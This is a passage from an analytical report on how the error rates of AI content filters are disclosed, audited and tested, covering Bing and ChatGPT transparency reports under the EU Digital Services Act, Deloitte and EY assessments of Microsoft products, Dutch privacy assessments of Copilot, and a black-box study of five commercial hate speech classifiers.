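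Microsoft's argument is strongest for answers, because Bing's own model wrote the text being withheld and no user provided it. The argument also has some merit for prompts like "how much paracetamol is dangerous?", which is legal and needn't break any rule. A filter that blocks this prompt is meant to prevent a harmful answer, not to police what the user wrote.

The argument is weaker when the prompt itself breaks the rules. If a user asks Image Creator, Bing's picture generator, for a sexual image of a neighbour, the user has provided the request, and Microsoft may block it and suspend the account. Microsoft could reply that "provided" means provided for other people to see, since several of the definition's examples, such as demotion and loss of advertising income, concern published material. But these are only examples, and account suspension is another.

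Microsoft's treatment of uploaded pictures also undermines this reply. When someone uploads a photograph to search for similar ones, Bing doesn't publish it or show it to other users. Yet Microsoft counts blocked uploads as content "provided by recipients of the service" in its 2025 report. A typed prompt reaches Bing in much the same way, so it is hard to see why it wouldn't count too.

OpenAI's reporting is broader. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ordinary ChatGPT conversations among the services covered, along with ChatGPT's search function, customised chatbots called GPTs, a developer forum and the Sora 1 video generator. It doesn't repeat Microsoft's argument. A company can report more than it has to, so this doesn't settle what the law means, but it shows that a chatbot provider can use the same templates.

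### What appeal counts show

Bing publishes several counts, mostly about its image tools. The table includes figures from Microsoft's report for the second half of 2024.

| Period | Appeals over image creation | Restrictions on access to image creation | Suspected child abuse images blocked at upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 6,591 | 13,687 | 162,608 |
| January to June 2025 | 3,711 | 8,253 | 152,961 |
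| January to June 2026 | 1,817, including video | Not in the written report | Not in the written report |

Appeals fell by about half between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Bing's average monthly users in the EU rose from about 133 million to 172 million. These counts don't show that the filter became more accurate.

The appeals in the first two periods were against account suspensions, not single blocks. If Image Creator wrongly blocks a student's request for a picture of a battlefield without suspending the account, these figures don't include the mistake. Microsoft attributes all the restrictions in those periods to attempts to bypass the safety systems, so the appeals come from an unusual group of users.

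The number of appeals also depends on how many people Microsoft suspends. Between the first two periods, appeals fell by 44% and restrictions fell by 40%. There were 48 appeals for every 100 restrictions in the first period and 45 in the second, so most of the fall in appeals happened because there were fewer suspensions to appeal. The written report for 2026 doesn't give the number of restrictions, so readers can't check the latest fall in the same way.

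The same person can appeal several times, so these ratios do not mean that nearly half the suspended users appealed. Microsoft counted the 2024 and 2025 appeals worldwide, so dividing them by the number of EU users would be meaningless.

The outcomes of appeals would be more informative than the number of appeals. Davy notes that Meta took action against 66.6 million pieces of content for nudity and sexual activity in one quarter of late 2024, about twice as many as in the quarter before. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was blocking more innocent posts, which the number of appeals alone would not have shown. Bing's written reports omit the number of successful appeals.

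Successful appeals are an incomplete measure of over-blocking, because many people don't appeal and some groups are more likely to appeal than others. They provide almost no information about under-blocking, since a user who gets a harmful answer has no suspension to appeal.

### Copilot's and ChatGPT's reports

Bing's six-monthly reports also covered a chatbot, Copilot in Bing, until Microsoft launched Microsoft Copilot as a separate consumer service on 1 October 2024. From July to September that year, Microsoft restricted use of the chatbot temporarily in 24 cases and permanently in 8, all for attempts to bypass the safety systems, and received no appeals.

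Microsoft lists separate 2025 reports for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the image tool Designer and "MAI Copilot", which is apparently the consumer chatbot. Unlike Bing, these services do not have the DSA designation that requires reports every six months, so Microsoft must report on them only once a year. A change to Copilot's filter in January 2026 might therefore not appear in a report until early 2027.

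To interpret the counts in OpenAI's report for 2025, readers need to know how it defines them. OpenAI sometimes warns users before taking further action, and it counts these warnings as suspensions of the service. If it warned 900 people and suspended 100, the report would show 1,000 suspensions. When one piece of content leads to several actions, such as removing it and closing the account, OpenAI counts each one.

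The cover letter says nothing about automated tools except that people oversee them and that safeguards reduce mistaken or disproportionate outcomes. It contains no error rates and refers readers to the data files for the official figures.

### Product notes and model documents

Companies also publish documents for their customers. Microsoft's application cards describe what a product can do, its intended uses and its limitations. The card for Microsoft 365 Copilot refers readers to the company's Responsible AI Transparency Report, which describes how Microsoft governs and tests its AI products. Amazon's AI service cards similarly cover intended uses, limitations and design choices.

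These documents can help a hospital decide whether a product suits its needs. But to choose a blocking threshold, the hospital needs to know how many questions from its own patients and doctors the filter would wrongly block, and it can't learn that from a list of limitations.

The documents that accompany new models contain more figures, but many measure the model rather than the filter. Anthropic's system cards report how often a model responds safely to harmful test requests and how often it declines harmless ones. OpenAI's cards for the GPT-5 series use conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Google's 2025 cards for its Gemini models report changes from an earlier model without the underlying rates, so a fall of ten percentage points in unsafe answers could mean a drop from 30% to 20% or from 11% to 1%.

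Each company also writes its own test questions, so a lower rate of wrongful refusals may only mean that its harmless questions sounded less dangerous. A customer can compare two models more reliably by running the same questions through both.

Some technical documents do give figures for the filters themselves. The precision-recall figures for OpenAI's moderation service help researchers compare versions of the classifier, but they don't show how many mistakes it makes at the one cut-off per category that developers use when they rely on OpenAI's flags. The false positive rate that Anthropic published for its weapons classifier is more useful for estimating over-blocking because it comes from real traffic. But a filter can have a very low false positive rate because it blocks hardly anything, so the rate is more informative alongside recall.

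### ChatGPT's new duties

ChatGPT's designation on 31 August 2026 changed what OpenAI has to disclose. The designation was based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025 and had quickly grown to 159.1 million.

The European Commission gives OpenAI four months from the notification to meet its new duties under the DSA, and names January 2027 as the deadline. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the same month. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November. This report uses the Commission's date because the Commission notified OpenAI and enforces the deadline.

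From then on, OpenAI has to report every six months instead of once a year. Article 42 allows two months for the first report, so it should appear by about the start of March 2027. OpenAI also has to assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI announced shortly before the designation that it would allow advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, and it must publish a searchable collection of them.

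OpenAI will have to publish its risk assessment, the measures it has taken and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report, under Article 42. The public may therefore have to wait until long after January to read how OpenAI weighed over-blocking against under-blocking.

It is unclear how much these documents will cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They argue for including ordinary chat in the risk assessment because it might count as a "related system".

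A narrow reading would make error rates much less useful, even if the same filter served both search and conversation. Someone searching for train times sends the filter very different text from someone who spends the night talking about suicide. Precision depends on the share of traffic that is harmful, so a figure measured on searches could greatly understate or overstate precision in private conversations.

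### What a useful report would contain

To judge a filter, readers need to know how much content it checks, how much it blocks, how often it blocks content wrongly and how often it misses content it should block. A provider could publish the following figures every six months, separately for prompts and responses.

| Figure | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Number of items checked and blocked in each harm category | How much the filter affects ordinary use |
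| Precision, from a random sample of blocked items | How many blocks were mistakes |
| Recall, from a sample that includes items let through | How much harmful content the filter missed |
| False positive rate for each major language and user group | Who bears the cost of over-blocking |
| Thresholds, and the dates of any changes | Whether a rise in blocks came from the settings or from users |
| Appeals, number of people appealing and successful appeals | Whether wrongly blocked or suspended users get a remedy |
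| How often reviewers disagreed | How far to trust the other figures |

Most of these disclosures take fairly little work to produce. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a few hundred blocked items. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed items are scattered through an enormous amount of harmless text.

In the earlier example of a million prompts, the filter at its loose setting let through 991,275, of which 1,250 were harmful, or about 13 in every 10,000. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these, they could easily find as few as 6 harmful prompts or as many as 20 by chance, and would then estimate recall at 86% or 65% when the true figure was 75%. They could get a better estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily from prompts that scored just below the threshold and correcting for this in the calculation. A company should therefore publish its sample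 size and a margin of error with its recall.

Providers have some reasonable grounds for withholding figures, since a table of recall by subject could show malicious users which requests are most likely to get through. Article 42 lets companies remove information from their published risk and audit reports if it would create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security, harm users or reveal confidential information. They must still give the Commission the complete reports, with their reasons for the cuts.

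The risk that people will use published details to evade a filter justifies keeping the exact threshold for questions about biological weapons secret. It is a much weaker reason to hide how often a filter blocks harmless questions about religion or history. A company could publish false positive rates for every category and give only a broad range for recall, the share of harmful content the filter catches, in the most dangerous categories.

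In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall. Facebook gave another reason for not doing so, replying that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures. Davy points out that the company already used such measures internally and still had not published them more than six years later. Ambiguity is a real problem, particularly for hate speech, but a company can deal with it by reporting how often its reviewers disagreed.

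Chatbot providers have a stronger privacy argument than social networks for not publishing their filters' error rates, because somebody has to read private conversations to measure the errors. Reviewers could read conversations from users who consented, with names and other identifying details removed. Users who consent may differ from those who don't, so the estimates would be less reliable, especially for subjects such as abuse and suicide.

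Companies also risk bad publicity if they publish honest figures while their competitors don't. A provider that tests its filter on difficult cases and reports a recall of 60% will look worse than one that uses easy cases and reports 98%. Shared definitions and test methods would reduce this problem, but the EU's templates specify the measures without requiring a common test.

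## Assessments with access to the provider

Checking a provider's error rates requires access to the records behind them. Providers give this access to some assessors, including accountants who audit a company's compliance with the DSA, consultants who review a product, and privacy specialists who examine it for a customer.

### How an assessor works

The assessor and the client first agree on the scope of the assessment, meaning the service, rules and period it covers. They also need criteria for judging the service. It is fairly easy to test whether a filter blocks no more than 1% of harmless prompts, but hard to test whether it is "proportionate".

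The assessor then gathers evidence. Suppose a provider states that a manager approves every change to a blocking threshold. The assessor can read the written procedure, interview the engineers, pick 25 changes from the system's log and look for a record of approval for each. To check a published error rate, the assessor can recalculate it from the original records or run a sample of old prompts through the filter again.

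Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only whether they noticed anything that suggests a problem. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to give an opinion on whether the company complied. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. For example, if 11% of threshold changes lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would still contain none of those changes about one time in twenty.

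An opinion on a filter can answer three very different questions.

| Question | Typical evidence | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a process for controlling errors exist? | Written procedures, job descriptions | Whether anybody follows it |
| Do employees follow it? | Logs, approvals, a sample of past decisions | Whether the decisions were right |
| Does the filter make few errors? | A fresh check of blocked and unblocked items | Whether the policy itself is acceptable |

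A company could pass on the first two questions by meeting every month about its filter and keeping full minutes, even if it recorded at every meeting that seven in eight blocks were mistakes.

### Deloitte's audit of Bing

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. They pay for it themselves, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) points out. Deloitte carried out Bing's first audit, which covered 25 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, and signed its report on 23 August 2024. Microsoft has published a version of the report without confidential details.

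Deloitte examined an assertion by Microsoft's managers, who listed the obligations that applied to Bing and stated which it had met. Microsoft also wrote the audit criteria and the descriptions of its controls. Deloitte aimed for reasonable assurance, and it chose the tests, drew the conclusions and made recommendations.

For each obligation, the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explain why it could not reach one (what accountants call a disclaimer).

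| Conclusion | Obligations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17 | Proportionate enforcement of Bing's terms; cooperation with the auditor |
| Positive with comments | 10 | Assessing and reducing risks; counting appeals |
| Negative | 3 | Letting users opt out of profiling; the public library of advertisements |
| Disclaimer | 5 | Reporting the accuracy and error rates of automated moderation |

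In Bing's first audit, Deloitte's overall opinion was that Bing had complied except for the problems it listed, which counts as a negative opinion under the DSA. The three negative conclusions concerned parts of the service other than the filter, so they are not evidence that the filter worked badly. One of Bing's three recommender systems that used profiling gave EU users no way to opt out until the last day of the audit period. The other two negative conclusions were about the advertisement library, which didn't name who had paid for each advertisement.

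### The missing opinion on error rates

Deloitte's disclaimer on Article 15(1)(e), which covers error rates, is its most important conclusion for content filters. Deloitte issued it because Microsoft lacked sufficient formal controls over how it prepared its transparency reports, and because Microsoft's systems were too complex for Deloitte to check the information another way. Deloitte recommended that Microsoft list the systems that supply data for the reports and diagram how data moves between them. This suggests that in 2024 Microsoft had no complete record of where its figures came from.

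Microsoft's managers nevertheless asserted that Bing had complied with all five obligations on which Deloitte gave no opinion, but they conceded that they could not supply enough evidence.

Even with better records, Deloitte would have had no benchmark for deciding what counts as an adequate error indicator, because Microsoft's criteria for Article 15(1)(e) define "machine-readable format" and "easily comprehensible" but not accuracy or error. A positive opinion would have meant only that Microsoft had reported its errors properly, however many there were.

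Under Article 42(1), Deloitte concluded that Microsoft had published its transparency reports on time. Among other things, it checked whether the reports contained the information that Article 15 requires, including on error rates. The two conclusions are compatible if Deloitte checked under Article 42 that the information was present but could not establish under Article 15 that it was correct.

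Deloitte could check the number of appeals more thoroughly. It recalculated the figures in two transparency reports and traced them to Bing's mailbox and incident records, with a materiality threshold of 5%. Presumably, if Microsoft had reported 1,000 appeals, an error of fewer than about 50 would not have changed Deloitte's conclusion.

### Risk assessments and proportionality

For Article 34, Deloitte read Microsoft's assessment of the risks Bing poses, along with its drafts and approvals. It checked that the assessment included every risk named in the law and recalculated the scores Microsoft had used to rank them. For Article 35, on reducing those risks, Deloitte checked that Microsoft had matched its measures to the types listed in the law and that the risk ratings fell once Microsoft took the measures into account.

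Deloitte's conclusion on both articles was positive with comments. On Article 35, it commented that Microsoft had not formally linked each measure to a control and had no formal system for monitoring the measures, including tracking and evaluating metrics. These gaps weaken the lower risk ratings. Suppose Microsoft rated the risk of sexual images of real people as high without its filter and low with it. Recalculating the scores would confirm the arithmetic, but the lower rating would still depend on Microsoft's own estimate of how many such images the filter stops.

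The criteria don't help much here either. Article 35 requires measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Microsoft's benchmark for that phrase repeats "reasonable" and "proportionate" with slight elaboration and omits "effective".

Article 14(4) requires providers to enforce restrictions proportionately and with regard to users' rights, and this duty covers the choice of a blocking threshold. Deloitte gave Bing an unqualified positive conclusion on it. Microsoft's benchmark for acting diligently and proportionately was acting "in a conscientious, balanced manner". Deloitte examined a sample of Microsoft's moderation measures, including automated ones, and a sample of concerns that users had submitted. The second sample would not include users who were wrongly blocked but didn't report it, such as a teacher who gave up after Bing blocked a history question.

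Bing's generative AI features were at least partly within the audit's scope, since the terms of use for Copilot and Image Creator were among the documents Deloitte checked. But Deloitte expressly gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of Bing's algorithmic systems. Microsoft defines these as systems that rely on algorithms to produce outputs or results, a definition that covers classifiers. The audit therefore offers some evidence that Microsoft had processes and followed them, but no assurance about how often Bing's filters were wrong.

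Deloitte's recommendations on these points had deadlines between January and May 2025. Microsoft states that, where applicable, it adopts an implementation report in response to its auditor's recommendations. The DSA lets a company reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it has done instead.

Google's audits also start from the company's own statement. The audit of its app store, Google Play, for June 2024 to May 2025 (Google, 2025) opens with a report by Google's managers on the store's compliance and a list of their determinations for each provision. The independent accountants' report follows. An app store is very different from a chatbot, so even a thorough audit of Google Play would reveal little about the filters on Gemini.

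### EY's review of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft makes a stronger claim about the safeguards in its workplace assistant. Writing for Microsoft, Bell (2025) says in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* that the accountancy and consulting firm EY "validated the technical robustness of these layered safeguards". The safeguards are Microsoft's classifiers and its standing instructions to the model.

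EY's account, EY's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI*, is more limited. EY assessed Copilot against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It reports the following checks:

- whether Microsoft assessed the possible effects of each AI feature and tested it against simulated misuse before release
- whether the product's design included classifiers and standing instructions
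- whether Microsoft monitored the live product and had alerts for unusual behaviour
- whether product teams had people responsible for AI risks

EY concludes that Microsoft's "approach to responsible AI is both intentional and technically robust". This gives Bell's claim some basis, but Bell applies EY's praise for the approach to the safeguards themselves, and a sensible approach can still produce a filter with poor recall.

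Neither account reports recall, a false positive rate, a blocking threshold or the number of test prompts. EY says Microsoft's engineers track accuracy, success rates, uptime and attempts to bypass the safeguards, but gives no values. EY could have made the same statement about the design of Copilot's filter whether the filter missed one harmful prompt in ten or nine in ten.

Copilot received its ISO 42001 certificate from an external auditor in March 2025. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that an independent auditor has since recertified it, finding no failures to meet the standard and suggesting no improvements. The certificate covers Microsoft's system for managing AI, including governance, risk assessment and human oversight, and this is a good result for that system. But the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for a filter.

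### The Dutch privacy assessments

The most specific outside criticism of Copilot's filters comes from customers. SURF, which buys and negotiates technology for Dutch universities and other educational institutions, hired the Dutch consultancy Privacy Company to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft 365 Copilot. EU privacy law requires a DPIA when an organisation plans to use personal data in ways likely to create high risks for people. The Dutch central government's purchasing team for Microsoft products also carried one out, according to SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024).

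The first assessment for SURF was 213 pages long and identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to Computable. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reported in December that SURF had advised institutions not to use Copilot for the time being. The assessment covered only the paid education version, which Microsoft does not offer to anyone under 18, so it did not examine risks to children.

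Privacy Company read Microsoft's documents and also tested Copilot. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) reports that the testers used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser while intercepting the data it sent. They recorded 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic messages to Microsoft about how the software is running and how people use it. In answer to one of the testers' questions, Copilot listed five recent scientific papers with different titles, all of which pointed to the same document in the testers' own files.

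By September 2025, Microsoft had taken or promised measures against all four high risks. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rated two of them medium and now listed nine low risks. The medium risks were inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's 18-month retention of usage data. SURF withdrew its general advice against Copilot but told institutions to limit its use. Most of the low ratings also depended on institutions taking their own precautions.

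### Why a privacy assessor cares about the filter

Over-blocking can make personal data misleading. Suppose a university's personnel officer asks Copilot to summarise a student's complaint against a lecturer, and the filter stops Copilot from repeating the lecturer's threats. The summary might make a serious complaint look trivial.

Privacy Company gave the filters as one reason for keeping the two risks at medium. It wanted more information about the filters and options to adjust them or switch them off. It named two, the ordinary filter for harmful content and a newer one for "workplace harms". Kimmijser (2026), writing for Microsoft in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, says the second filter helps to prevent AI models from judging or evaluating employees on the basis of workplace communications. It might block a manager's request to identify the team member who sounds least committed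 in emails, but it might also block a personnel officer's request to summarise an appraisal written by a human manager.

An institution can't easily predict which of these the filter will block. According to PPC Land, Microsoft had published four sentences about the purpose of the workplace filter. It was unclear whether Microsoft still intended to document the filter's definitions and severity scale in as much detail as those for harmful content. Microsoft's documentation of its harmful content scale has ambiguities, but it lets a customer identify the hard cases.

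Microsoft had earlier promised the Dutch government that by 4 April 2025 it would investigate ways for customers to assess how its responsible-AI mechanisms affect personal data, but it did not commit to providing them. Five months after that date, Privacy Company was still asking for information and controls. In September 2025, Microsoft finished introducing its setting for switching off harmful content protection, but it has no intermediate level.

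In May 2026, Kimmijser reported that a new assessment had left the Dutch advice unchanged and the same two risks at medium. On accuracy, Microsoft says that Copilot supports people who make decisions and that users should check its answers. This advice is reasonable for invented papers, which a careful reader can look up, but it helps much less with filtering, because the personnel officer would have to read the whole complaint to notice that a threat is missing from the summary.

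SURF has asked institutions to share all complaints about inaccurate personal data, including complaints about incorrect filtering. These complaints could become one of the few records of over-blocking that the provider doesn't control. Like appeals, though, they could not be used to calculate an error rate.

### Who pays and who sets the criteria

An assessor who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid offending it. Deloitte and EY worked for Microsoft, while Privacy Company worked for one of Microsoft's customers. The three used different criteria.

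| Assessor | Client | Source of the criteria | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Microsoft | The DSA, with Microsoft's benchmarks | Internal documents, records and systems |
| EY | Microsoft | ISO 42001 | Internal documents, product design and monitoring systems |
| Privacy Company | SURF, a customer | Data protection law | The product, its network traffic and Microsoft's answers |

Deloitte also audits Microsoft's accounts, helps with its tax returns and carries out checks for its acquisitions. Article 37(3) of the DSA prohibits an auditor from selling the company other services related to the matters it audits, from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it. It also bans fees that depend on the result. But it doesn't prohibit unrelated work, which may be worth far more to the firm than the DSA audit.

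In its audit, Deloitte issued three negative conclusions and five disclaimers, which is good evidence that it was willing to report bad news about its client. It also has to follow professional standards, and its reputation would suffer if regulators found that it had approved false claims. The audit is weaker evidence that Deloitte could uncover a hidden problem, because Microsoft itself identified the recommender system that lacked an opt-out, and anyone could have noticed the missing names in the public advertisement library.

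EY's position is more awkward because it benefits when customers trust Copilot. Its case study describes the firm as Microsoft's "long-time adviser and alliance partner", and its task was to help improve Copilot's safeguards as well as evaluate them. *Everyday AI with Microsoft 365 Copilot* also advertises EY's services for companies that want to adopt the product. EY's observations may still be accurate, but a buyer should read the case study as a statement by a business partner.

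Privacy Company's client, SURF, had the opposite interest because it could use every documented weakness in its negotiations with Microsoft. That could encourage an assessor to overstate risks, but the lower risk ratings in the second assessment suggest that Privacy Company was willing to acknowledge Microsoft's improvements.

The criteria for an audit may affect its result even more than who pays for it. The DSA requires a concise summary of a service's terms, and Microsoft's benchmark was a summary with 88% fewer words than the full agreement. The DSA also requires independent compliance staff, and Microsoft counted teams as independent if they reported to different corporate vice presidents. An honest auditor could confirm both facts without deciding whether the summary was clear or the staff were free to object. Microsoft's managers wrote that they would keep setting their own benchmarks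 but hoped for clarification from the EU. If the European Commission specified how to measure a filter's errors, auditors could apply the same test to every company, regardless of who paid them.

Readers outside the company also see less than the assessor does. Microsoft published the non-confidential version of Deloitte's report, and Deloitte states that only Microsoft and the regulators should rely on it. Some of Microsoft's promised improvements to Copilot were also confidential, so universities had to plan without being able to examine them. KPMG (2026) found that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, both designated under the DSA in mid-2024, had still not published an audit report by December 2025.

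### What only an insider can measure

Defenders of paid audits can reply that nobody else could do the work. An outsider who sends test prompts cannot see the filter's logs, its exact thresholds or the mix of real users' requests. Without these, even an independent test cannot measure the filter's precision in everyday use.

This is a strong argument for giving assessors access, but access doesn't guarantee they will measure errors. Article 37 entitles auditors to all relevant data and to answers to their questions. Deloitte concluded that Microsoft had cooperated, but still could not give an opinion on the error rates because the controls and records it needed were missing.

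With good records, an assessor could measure this tradeoff from a small sample. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the strict setting blocked 15,675 prompts that the loose setting let through, and 750 of them were harmful. An assessor with access to the filter's scores could draw a random 400 of those 15,675 prompts and have people judge them. They would probably find between 11 and 28 harmful ones, which would imply that the strict setting wrongly blocks between 13 and 35 harmless prompts for each extra harmful one it catches. The range is wide, but it would let a regulator reject a provider's claim that the stricter setting has almost no downside for users.

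## Tests by outside researchers

In a black-box test, outside researchers send their own text to a filter and record what it returns, without seeing how the filter produced that result. Unlike paid assessors, they cannot sample the provider's logs. They often need only a customer account, so the provider doesn't choose the questions or approve the results.

### Designing the test

A writers' union that wants to test the violence filter in a writing app first has to choose a policy to test against. If it uses the app's published rules, an error is a filtering decision that breaks the company's own policy. If the union writes a policy that protects all lawful fiction, some of the "errors" will be disagreements with the company about what the app should allow.

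The union then collects harmful and harmless texts. Recipes and weather reports are too easy for the filter to classify, so the union also needs harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, like those in *POLY-GUARD*. It could pair the novelist's stabbing scene with a message that threatens a neighbour in much the same words. A filter that blocks both is probably reacting to the mention of a knife. The union should also include some ordinary text, because a test of only hard cases would exaggerate how often the filter interferes with everyday writing.

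To compare how a filter treats different groups, researchers need sentences that differ only in the group they mention. To compare how it performs across languages, they need translations of the same texts and some texts originally written in each language, because translations can lack slang and sound unnatural.

Several people should label each text without seeing the filter's decision. The union can then report how often the labellers agreed, and check whether its results change when it leaves out the texts they disagreed on.

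Next, the union sends the texts through the public interface in random order, each in a new conversation. It should record the date, the software version, the settings and the full response, including any score, severity grade or error code. A record that contains only "blocked" or "not blocked" can't show whether a different threshold would have helped. Sending some texts several times shows how much the decisions vary by chance.

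Finally, the union calculates recall and the false positive rate for each group and language. It repeats the test whenever the provider updates the filter, using the old texts for comparison and some new ones the provider has never received.

### How many texts are enough

If the union expects a false positive rate p and wants to measure it to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

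n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

harmless texts. For a rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives

n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,000

The filter would wrongly block about 60 of these texts, and the union could report a rate between about 1.5% and 2.5%. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many texts. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point for each of eight religious or ethnic groups would take about 24,000 texts.

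A comparison can need fewer texts if the difference is large. With about 1,140 harmless texts about each of two groups, the union would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the filter wrongly blocked 4% of the texts about one group and 2% of the texts about the other.

Even a filter that catches all 300 harmful texts in a test could still miss about 1% of such texts. If a filter misses a share m of harmful texts, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% for a miss rate of 1%. In the earlier example of a million prompts, a filter with that miss rate would miss 50 of the 5,000 harmful ones.

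Sending the texts is cheap. One of Microsoft's services cost 40 cents per 1,000 requests when researchers audited it in 2024, so 3,000 texts would have cost $1.20. Labelling takes much more effort. If three people each spend 30 seconds on each of 3,300 texts, they will need more than 80 hours in total.

These margins cover only chance variation among texts like those in the test, not differences between the test and real traffic, which outsiders can't see. In the earlier example, the loose setting had a precision of 43% when 0.5% of the traffic was harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 89% if 5% of the traffic were harmful and 7% if 0.05% were. Researchers could not determine which of these figures applies by running a larger test.

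### Five hate speech services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest black-box tests of commercial filters. It covers five services that score text for hate speech or toxicity: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. Azure Content Moderator is separate from Azure AI Content Safety, the filter described in earlier sections. The tests ran from March to August 2024 and used about five million queries.

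The researchers used four existing collections of labelled English text. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate written by people. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences that express hostility indirectly, usually without slurs. One example is the claim that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin.

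| Service | Hate missed, ToxiGen | Hate missed, SBIC | Harmless text flagged, Civil Comments | Harmless text flagged, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 25.1% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 22.4% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 42.0% | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% (probably 56.0%) | 53.4% | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 55.0% | 3.3% | 42.3% |

OpenAI's ToxiGen result seems to contain a printing error. Half the sentences in that test were hateful, so accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of the two error rates. The published rates, 5.6% for false alarms and 33.2% for misses, would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit by three of the same researchers (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer), gives 33.2% for false alarms and 56.0% for misses, which doesn't fit either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0%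 would fit, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point and later swapped the columns.

With that correction, every service except Google's missed more than half of the implicit hate in ToxiGen. Google's missed less because it flagged so many sentences, including harmless ones. Of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, 200 hateful and 200 harmless, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

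### Separating the classifier from its threshold

A high miss rate can come from a poor classifier or from a badly chosen threshold. To tell these apart, Hartmann and colleagues also calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

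On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 82.9%, meaning its scores separated the two kinds fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences but also flagged more harmless ones. On HateXplain, Google's AUC was 52.2%, barely better than guessing, so no threshold could have fixed its results.

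The services also divide hate into different categories. For each service, the researchers chose the categories closest to the dataset's definition of hate and used the highest score among them. This makes the comparison fairer, but a developer may use the scores differently. In their analysis of single words, for example, the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as hate, while Jigsaw, the Google company behind Perspective, gives developers guidance on interpreting scores of 0.7 and 0.9.

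### Swapping one word

Error rates alone can't prove that a filter reacts to the name of a group, because the harmless texts about gay people might be harder to classify than those about women. To rule this out, the researchers replaced a word for a marginalised group in a sentence with a word for the corresponding dominant group, then compared the scores of the two versions. They used 34 word pairs to make 25,738 pairs of sentences from simple templates and 9,190 from HateXplain.

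If a service gives "My brother is a straight man" a hate score of 0.10 and "My brother is a gay man" a score of 0.34, the difference is −0.24, and only the word "gay" can have caused it. In the study, the average difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+".

Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service and in both sets of sentences. Amazon's scores rose most for words about Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless sentences, perhaps because a sentence that is already hateful has little room to score higher. OpenAI's scores changed least with these swaps. Words for Latin American people often scored slightly lower than "white", which may help explain why some services missed hate against them.

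The training data may explain this pattern. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral group words were labelled as hate. A classifier trained on similar data could make fewer errors by treating the word itself as evidence of hate.

Google's service wrongly flagged a very large share of harmless sentences about some groups. Replacing the word "Muslim" made little difference to its scores, so the swaps don't explain these errors. The researchers suggest that the service may have reacted to related words, such as "Islam", and call for further work.

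### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

To find out why the services had made their mistakes, the researchers then hid different combinations of words in each misclassified text and calculated how much each word contributed to the score. This took more than a million queries and, for the slowest services, two weeks of continuous requests. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false alarms on ToxiGen, 26 were names for groups. Words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences pass.

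Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and assigned each a cause. The table shows some of the results.

| Cause | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: neutral text naming a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| False alarms: counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| False alarms: reclaimed slurs | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
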